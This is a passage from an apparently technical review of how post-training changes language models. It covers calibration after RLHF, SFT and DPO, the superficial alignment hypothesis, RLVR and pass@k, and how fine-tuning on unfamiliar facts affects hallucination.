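Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and recommend placing the answer in the user's message as an easy way to get better confidence estimates. They found an effect in the same direction on maths problems, on questions without listed options, and in OpenAI's proprietary model GPT-5.2, whose confidence was 8 to 22 points higher for the assistant's answers.

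The weights were the same, so the prompt must have caused the difference. But for the percentage and the verbal scale, the prompts also asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the difference.

A lower ECE here is also weak evidence that the models became better at telling right from wrong. Three of every four options were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would reduce the ECE. On the percentage question, average confidence fell by 18.1 points and average ECE by 17.9, which is close to what a uniform reduction would produce. The Qwen3 results on the verbal scale are stronger evidence. Those two models' Brier scores fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to about 0.06, far below the 0.1875 that would result from giving every option 25% confidence. The models could tell right options from wrong ones, but much of that ability did not show in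 the assistant format.

### Which training stage causes overconfidence

Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and with solved examples in the prompt. A version of their models trained with RLHF appeared badly miscalibrated. Calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed similar harm from RLHF, even though average exam scores in the same report barely changed. Developers have largely stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

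Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attributed poorer calibration to instruction tuning rather than to RLHF, which was the obvious suspect because it came last in these models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on two sets of instructions and measured calibration on ordinary text, on MMLU and on a factual test in which the model had to produce the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration on all three, while accuracy stayed roughly stable.

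Training on Alpaca, a set of examples generated by an OpenAI model, did more harm than training on the same number of conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's examples were too similar to one another. The harm usually grew over three passes through the data. It was much smaller with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

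They then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to its calibration. This is a weak test of RLHF because the model was already miscalibrated and they used LoRA for this stage to save computing power. Their results suggest that LoRA limits damage to calibration.

### Confidence in a meaning

The probability of a token is a poor measure of confidence in a free-form answer. A model could write "1931", "It opened in 1931" or "The bridge dates from 1931", and each wording has its own probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the model's confidence in the meaning of an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, usually with the help of another language model. Confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. If 35 of the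 50 samples give 1931 in some wording, the model's confidence in that date is 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and maths. Nearly all the base models, even the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were overconfident, meaning they repeated one answer more consistently than its accuracy justified.

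Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the training loss. Suppose that on each of many questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from it would lower the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. This adjustment should be easy if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. They have only partial proofs for these later steps.

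If this explanation is right, step-by-step reasoning should upset calibration, because the model can't predict its final answer in advance. On maths problems, reasoning upset calibration even in base models. Their most common answer to grade-school problems was almost always right but appeared in too few of the samples, so the models were underconfident. Reasoning can therefore make a tuned model look miscalibrated even if tuning didn't harm its calibration.

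SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while DPO and reinforcement learning do not, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after those stages. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on identical data and also finds good calibration only after SFT. But it started from a model that was already tuned, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and for maths and trivia questions the rejected response in its DPO pairs was an empty string, unlike in ordinary preference data.

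These results seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that SFT was the stage that harmed calibration. The data may explain the difference, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in training. *Know When You're Wrong* used training data that included trivia and maths from the same benchmarks it used to measure calibration. Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small set of general instructions and tested on exams and Wikipedia. SFT could therefore preserve calibration on the kinds of questions it covers and damage it on others, though neither study tested this directly.

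### Rescaled confidence or lost information

Kadavath and colleagues found that a very simple adjustment repaired most of the damage in their RLHF model. A language model computes a score zᵢ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. With two options and T = 2.5, a confidence of 98% becomes 83%, and 80% becomes 64%. The most likely option stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. Kadavath and colleagues found that setting T to 2.5 largely fixed the model's calibration on three different evaluations.

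Applying the same number to every question adds no information about which answers are doubtful. If it restores calibration, the scores must already have contained most of that information, and RLHF had mainly exaggerated the differences between scores. The invented model with an ECE of 0.168 and an unchanged AUROC is an example of this.

The RLHF objective shows how such an exaggeration could arise. Its exact solution is

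π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is again the model before this stage, r the reward and β the price of moving. Suppose the reward happens to rise in step with the old model's log-probability, so that r = c log π_ref. The solution then becomes π_ref raised to the power 1 + c/β, which is the old model at a lower temperature. Setting T to 1 + c/β would recover the old probabilities exactly. Real rewards are less convenient. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are right. If this bias varies between questions, one temperature can't undo it.

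Kadavath and colleagues described their test as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) later tested several ways to improve the calibration of four models trained with RLHF or DPO, chosen for their poor calibration. A temperature fitted on held-out questions removed only 42% to 60% of the ECE on exam questions from the same sources. For an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.113.

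The fitted temperatures did not always work well on a new test. On ARC-Challenge, they reduced ECE by 74% for Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, but by only 12% for OLMo 2 7B. The remaining error could reflect lost information. Tuning could also have inflated confidence more on some subjects than on others, which a single temperature can't correct.

Xiao and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the models on 3,000 exam questions with their answers. This lowered the Tülu model's ECE to 0.024 on similar questions, but on ARC-Challenge its ECE was 0.069, no better than the 0.068 from adjusting the temperature. Improvements from fine-tuning are weaker evidence about what survived the original tuning, because the extra training could teach the model something new. It raised the Tülu model's accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%, and a variant that also trained on the text of the questions raised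 it to 83.4%. Another method, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute to Luo and colleagues, uses the base model's confidence to correct the tuned model's. This can work even if the tuned model has lost the information, because the base model supplies it.

The temperature results therefore suggest that rescaling accounts for much of the damage, at least in some models. To test whether tuning also removed information, researchers would need to compare AUROC before and after tuning on questions that both models answer in the same way. If AUROC stayed level while ECE rose, the model's confidence would still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before. If AUROC fell, its confidence would have become less informative. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores for their six pairs but not AUROC, so their 13-point rise could reflect both rescaling and lost information.

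## How much of a tuned model's behaviour the base model can already produce

If tuning mostly rearranges probabilities that the base model already had, the base model should be able to produce much of a tuned model's behaviour with little or no training. Researchers have tested this with small training sets, prompts, changes to a single layer and repeated sampling.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

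"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform style. They used no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with the assistants available in April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

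A thousand examples can't have contained the facts needed for 300 varied prompts, so most of what LIMA got right must have come from pretraining. But a thousand examples could teach LIMA little that was new, so the result doesn't show what a million would do. The crowd workers also chose the response they thought was better, which doesn't test whether its facts were true.

### Three examples in a prompt

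Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) trained no models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The chat model answered a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model chose next. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were often stylistic or part of a refusal, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

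These percentages can make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is, because a single token can change the whole answer. If the base model would write "The Veldmark footbridge opened in 1931" and the tuned model writes "1958", every word but the last is the same. Likewise, an early "cannot" can turn a response into a refusal, and the base model may then continue it in much the same words as the tuned model. The overall percentage is therefore weaker evidence than Lin and colleagues' observation that the words carrying facts mostly did not shift.

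They then wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three examples in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 rated the responses for factuality, helpfulness and other qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 3.14 for factuality with a plain template and 4.16 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.26. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored higher for factuality than their tuned versions, at 4.50 against 4.29 and 4.65 against 4.54.

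The prompt didn't change the weights, so the base model must already have been able to produce the better answers. In one case, the prompted Mistral model correctly said that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, while the tuned version said it had not. Lin and colleagues suggest that tuning caused the model to lose this fact, but it may only have made the fact harder to retrieve. They also found that open models, including those prompted with URIAL, were weak at maths and coding, and they accept that these skills may still need tuning.

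### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat ratings were the wrong test. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time. A preference test like this can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

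They also trained base models from three families on sets of increasing size, in maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, for example, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. Such a curve can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it hadn't levelled off after the first few hundred examples. When GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type, the improvement in formatting was mostly complete after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning continued to fall.

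This is evidence against both the claim that a few examples are enough and the claim that tuning changes only style. It is weaker evidence that tuning taught a new ability, because the models may have become more reliable at a kind of reasoning they could already do some of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility.

Their other experiment tested facts, using 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. They wrote two questions about each event. One asked for the fact directly, and the other needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. They tested the base model and a copy that they had first tuned on two-step questions about older facts. They gave each model the news either by fine-tuning it on the direct questions and answers or by putting the event in the prompt.

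| Correct answers (%) | No news supplied | Fine-tuned on the news | News in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct question | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Reasoning-tuned copy, direct question | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Base model, two-step question | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Reasoning-tuned copy, two-step question | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts here, although the direct questions were also used in training, so the scores of 65 and 81 measure memorisation. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that earlier tuning on reasoning also helps a model learn new facts and use them. The table supports the claim about using facts better than the claim about learning them. On direct questions, the reasoning-tuned copy already led by 24 points without the news, and by only 16 after fine-tuning on it. On two-step questions, its lead barely changed, from 15 points to 18. With the news in the prompt, however,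 it led by 37 points on both kinds of question, so tuning had made it much better at using a fact in the prompt.

This experiment did not include Meta's own Instruct version because that model refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff, and attempts to train it to stop refusing damaged its other behaviour.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept all the layers that compute h exactly as they were in the base model and trained only a correction to the matrix, so that the scores became

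(W + ΔW) h.

Chen and colleagues chose the ΔW that minimised the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the tuned model's. Because the training targets came only from the tuned model, this training should not introduce knowledge from anywhere else. ΔW can change which token the model picks, but not how the earlier layers combine the words of a question. They call whatever ΔW can reproduce "superficial knowledge".

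In both sizes of Llama 2 that they tested, the correction alone removed toxic and harmful responses as completely as the full chat tuning did. On maths and factual questions it closed only part of the gap:

| Correct answers (%) | Base | Base with URIAL | Base with new output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
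| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 50 | 55 | 71 |

The TruthfulQA figures are the share of answers that were both true and informative. URIAL did much worse on this measure than its factuality ratings from GPT-4 would suggest, so those ratings probably depended partly on style. The new output layer reproduced nearly all of the TruthfulQA gain in the 7B model but only two thirds of it in the 13B model. Chen and colleagues attribute the remainder to reasoning and the use of context. In one of their examples, the model with the new output layer set out a shopping problem correctly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got the correct total of 694.

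The safety result shows that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without losing knowledge. The layers below the output were those of the base model, so they still held the same information when the model stopped giving harmful answers. The real chat tuning could change those layers, so this result doesn't establish whether it left their knowledge intact.

A failure of the method is harder to interpret, because the correction can use only information that a single multiplication can extract from h. If the base model holds the answer in a more complicated form, or needs different intermediate steps to reach it, correcting the output layer alone would fail even though a short prompt might succeed.

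### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, and trace much of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to make it perform a task.

They define a task T as a set of inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

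C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

Without a language model, a program that solved 90% of school maths problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to include everything needed to read and solve them. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }.

The information a pretrained model contains about a task can be measured by how much shorter the shortest program for that task becomes when it can use the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then claims that many tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

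No general procedure can find the shortest program, so researchers can establish only upper bounds on the complexity. If a 1,000-bit program reaches the target, the complexity is at most 1,000 bits, but someone may later find a 500-bit program that also reaches it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also had no practical way to estimate the complexity without a model, so they couldn't calculate the difference.

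Some programs added a compressed prompt, some carried compressed examples and fine-tuned the model on them before it answered, and others carried a small set of extra weights. Each program's length included the script and its data, but not standard software libraries, computing time or the work of finding a good program.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as large, brought the same model to 78.4%.

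The next comparison was between pretrained and post-trained versions of two smaller models, Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, scores stopped improving at about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) on GSM8K and about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. The post-trained versions of both models hardly improved beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes), and the post-trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8%.

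The 6.2-gigabyte figure almost certainly far overestimates what SmolLM3 lacked. It is about the size of the model itself, so the program could contain a complete replacement set of weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues produced such weights by training on a dataset they put at about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. In principle, a program could include the dataset instead and repeat the training, which would lower the bound more than a thousandfold.

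Other features of the comparison may exaggerate the effect of post-training. Both developers included GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also ran tests on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their experiments used the pretrained model from the end of its first training stage. If this one did too, the difference also includes the effect of midtraining, which for SmolLM3 meant another 3.2 trillion tokens.

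### Access and possession

Pretraining still raised the best score the models could reach by more than post-training did. With randomly set weights, the best program for Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. By this measure, the pretrained model already has most of what the task requires, and post-training makes it accessible with a much shorter program. This could also explain many of the questions that models answer correctly only after tuning.

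For facts, though, a short program isn't evidence that the base model already knew them. Choosing one year out of a century takes about 6.6 bits, so 151 kilobytes could hold the opening years of some 180,000 bridges in an agreed order. A program of that length could make a model give every year correctly even if the model had never encountered the bridges. The argument works better for GSM8K because the program can't list the answers to problems that its writer hasn't seen. To apply it to dates, researchers would need a set of facts far too large for the program to store.

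Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer some of the critics. If the definition includes the target score, it is no surprise that scores keep rising with more examples, since a higher target may need more information. Their reply to Chen and colleagues is also fair, because training only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B gave lower scores than other programs of similar or shorter length. That method is therefore a poor guide to how little information the model needs.

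But the new definition also changes the question, because the original hypothesis was partly that tuning teaches a format, whereas a short program may teach anything. Raghavendra and colleagues' evidence that tuning improves reasoning as well as style therefore still counts against the original version. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also do not specify how short a program, or how high a score, would make adaptation superficial. Without those thresholds, the hypothesis describes a matter of degree and is hard to refute.

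Lambert defends a similar middle position in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour latent in the base model, but he rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because the changes go well beyond style. A new post-training recipe for OLMoE, another Allen Institute model, raised its average score from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged.

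### Sampling the same question many times

Researchers can also look for hidden ability without adding any information, by giving the model many attempts. A model passes a problem at k samples, written pass@k, if at least one of k answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice, researchers draw n samples, at least as many as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is then

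pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. They average this over all the problems.

A tuned model can score higher than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but lower when each gets a hundred and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. In an invented test of two problems, the base model solves each in 5% of samples, while the tuned model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the tuned model 45%. With a hundred, the base model averages 99.4% and the tuned model 50%. The base model overtakes the tuned model at 14 attempts.

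RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning which rewards answers that pass a check, could plausibly produce this pattern. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in about 92% of groups of eight when the model solves the problem 1% of the time. Training on other problems still changes the weights, and may make the rare correct solution even rarer.

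### Whether RLVR extends or narrows the model's reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in maths, coding and problems that include images. For the maths tests, they compared base models with versions trained by RLVR without SFT first, and gave both the same prompt, which contained no solved examples. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5 7B solved after increasing amounts of GRPO training. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems, and the test problems were not in the training data.

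| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | Math-500, 1 sample | Math-500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on one attempt on Omni-MATH, but reduced the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts by five percentage points. On AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that a separately trained version of it solved.

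Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. In the table, the 150-step model did slightly better than the base model on Math-500 even with 256 samples. The model trained with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, solved 69.7% of the Omni-MATH test problems, also slightly more than the base model. The narrowing appeared mainly with longer training, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

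Part of the narrowing comes from less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved somewhat more problems given many attempts at each (large k), but still fewer than the base model. Simply sharpening the base model's probabilities, which may explain much of the overconfidence after RLHF, therefore doesn't account for the whole change.

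Some correct answers here could also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer at least once on 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the tuned model to four. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the tuned model to 23 of 25.

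*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) challenges the use of pass@k to measure reasoning. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are right. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR-trained version on five maths benchmarks, using a smaller language model to check the reasoning in each solution several times. It reports that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and ordinary pass@k counts these answers as successes. On this view, RLVR can improve reasoning even where pass@k shows no gain. The paper's theory covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee the same improvement on new ones.

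These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, because a base model can reason badly in most of the attempts that reach the right answer and still produce one valid solution among hundreds. Yue and colleagues checked whether such a solution existed, while CoT-Pass@K also reflects how often valid solutions occur at each number of attempts. Their manual checks covered few problems, so flawed reasoning could still have inflated the base models' scores on others.

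The evidence is stronger that other kinds of training can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 clearly beat its base model at every number of samples they tried. R1 is a stronger model, and training on its solutions meant the smaller model didn't have to discover them by chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR can't learn effectively from problems when none of the model's sampled answers are correct, but argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can go beyond the base model.

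A base model that solves a problem within 256 samples may still be unable to tell which sample is right. Picking one sample out of 256 takes up to eight bits of information per problem, which in a pass@k test come from the answer key. RLVR uses an answer key during training so that the model can do without one later. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may have the necessary knowledge, but unlike a model that solves it every time, it can't reliably give a user the answer.

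## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

When a released assistant and its base model give different answers, the cause is hard to identify because the developer changed many things at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers train copies of one base model on fine-tuning sets that differ in one property, then ask every copy the same factual questions. If the copies score differently, that property is the likely cause. But these fine-tuning sets are usually small and narrow, so the results may not hold for a full post-training recipe.

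### Training on facts the base model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the training facts were new to the model. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. The model answered without a document to consult ("closed-book"), and the test facts did not appear in the training data.

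They first had to find out which facts the base model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

- Highly known (24%): the most likely answer was right every time.
- Maybe known (23%): the most likely answer was right some of the time.
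- Weakly known (17%): the most likely answer was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

A fact that the model recalls once in a thousand attempts would probably be classified as unknown, but there seem to have been few such facts. After fine-tuning on any single group, the model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions.

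In training sets of the same size, a larger share of unknown facts led to lower test accuracy. To check whether this was only because the model had fewer useful examples to learn from, Gekhman and colleagues also removed the unknown facts and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference when training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, accuracy was much lower with the unknown facts than without them. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm came late in training.

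A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4.2 points. The observed fall for such a set, between the best stopping point and 50 passes, was from 43.0% to 38.8%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, though by less.

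Accuracy on highly known facts fell most in a copy of the model trained only on unknown facts. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Over the same period, the accuracy of a copy trained only on "maybe known" facts fell from 98.4% to 97.5%.

Gekhman and colleagues think that the model learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the unknown answers in the half-and-half set with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long they trained. But it answered only 56% to 59% of the questions, so it got 36% of all questions right at the best stopping point and 34% after 50 passes. The model trained on the original answers got 43.0% and 38.8%.

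Interference between facts is another possible explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the names from those facts' answers, even in unrelated contexts. Those names could displace answers the model had known well. A habit of guessing should mostly affect facts the model was unsure of, so the 40-point fall on highly known questions may point to interference, although accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

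### More examples and lower scores

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, varied the number of training examples as well as how familiar they were. They fine-tuned five Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on location questions from EntityQuestions. To measure familiarity, they had each base model complete every fact many times in different wordings, and sorted the facts into five levels by the share of correct completions. They trained each fine-tuned copy for a single pass through its training set, then averaged its test accuracy across the five levels, weighting each level equally.

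The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B on new location questions. The last two columns come from an experiment in which part of the training was undone.

| Base model's success on the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920, with 20% of parameters restored | 1,920, with 60% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never right | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
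| 25% to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 0.5 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 | 0.6 |

Ye and colleagues report that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. The difference is 13.69 points in their main results, but it compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 facts from the middle level of familiarity, so it combines the effects of quantity and familiarity. When both sets contained unknown facts, the drop was 8.86 points. They also report that performance varied by over 12% with familiarity, which is the gap between the unknown and middle levels at 1,920 examples.

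They conclude that 240 examples worked best for every type of data. The table doesn't quite support this, because the copy trained on the best-known facts did slightly better with 1,920. The large drops occurred with facts that the base model rarely or never got right.

After training on 1,920 unknown facts, the 8B model correctly answered 83.5% of the best-known test questions, compared with 93.2% for the copy trained on the best-known facts. It had also learned few of the new facts, correctly answering only 16.6% of its own training questions. In this study, the harm appeared before the model had learned most of the new facts, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found little harm until their model had done so. The two studies used different models, training settings and definitions of a known fact, any of which could explain the difference.

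### Undoing part of the training

To find out which changes did the damage, Ye and colleagues compared every parameter before and after fine-tuning. If p is its value before and s its value after, the relative change is

r = |s − p| / |p|.

They ranked the parameters by r and gradually restored the original values of those that had changed most. Restoring 20% of the parameters raised all five scores for the copies trained on 1,920 examples. For the copy trained on unknown facts, this reversed almost all of the drop in score relative to training on 240 examples.

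Ye and colleagues write in their summary that "up to 90% of parameter updates" do not contribute to knowledge. The 90% is a share of the total relative change, not of the parameters, and about a fifth of the parameters accounted for it. When they restored 60% of the parameters to their old values, accuracy fell to about 1%. The base model had known many of these facts, so the drop can't mean that its original parameters lacked them. More likely, the small remaining changes were needed to answer in the tuned format, or the mixture of old and new values didn't work together.

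Relative change is also a poor measure of how much training altered the network. A parameter that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has an r of 2, and one that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 has an r of 0.2, although the second moved 100 times as far. The ranking therefore favours parameters that started near zero.

The best proportion to restore also depended on the training data. Restoring 40% worked slightly better than restoring 20% for the copy trained on unknown facts, but cut the score of the copy at the 50% to 75% level from 57.7 to 6.9. Choosing the proportion after seeing the test scores makes the gains look larger than a developer could expect in practice.

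The experiment suggests that much of the damage was unnecessary. With 20% of its parameters restored, the copy trained on unknown facts still answered 15.2% of its training questions correctly, down from 16.6%, so it kept most of the little it had learned. But the experiment can't show whether the tuned model still had the old facts, because restoring base-model values may have put those facts back.

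In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) scaled down all the changes from instruction tuning evenly instead of reversing the largest. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added a scaled-down copy of the difference back to the base model, along with separate changes from training on new documents such as news articles. Halving both sets of changes worked well across three model families, so the benefit of tuning doesn't always require the full change.

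### Training only on what the base model can recall

A response in an instruction dataset usually contains more than one claim and may contain twenty, some familiar to the base model and some not. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote such responses to keep only the familiar claims. They started with 3,468 prompts and human-written responses from OASST1, a public collection.

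Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses an OpenAI model to split each response into separate claims and write five questions about every claim that requires factual knowledge. If a response says that the Veldmark footbridge opened in 1931, the questions might include "When did the Veldmark footbridge open?" and "Which bridge opened in Veldmark in 1931?" The base model answers each question twice. Becker and colleagues count the claim as known if answers to at least two questions imply it and answers to no more than two contradict it. Requiring two questions reduces the risk of counting a claim as known only because one question gave the answer away. Some contradictions are allowed because a vague question can have several right answers.

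The base version of Qwen3 4B passed this test on 79.4% of these claims. The OpenAI model then removed the other claims from the responses. For 302 prompts, too little was left, so it wrote a refusal instead.

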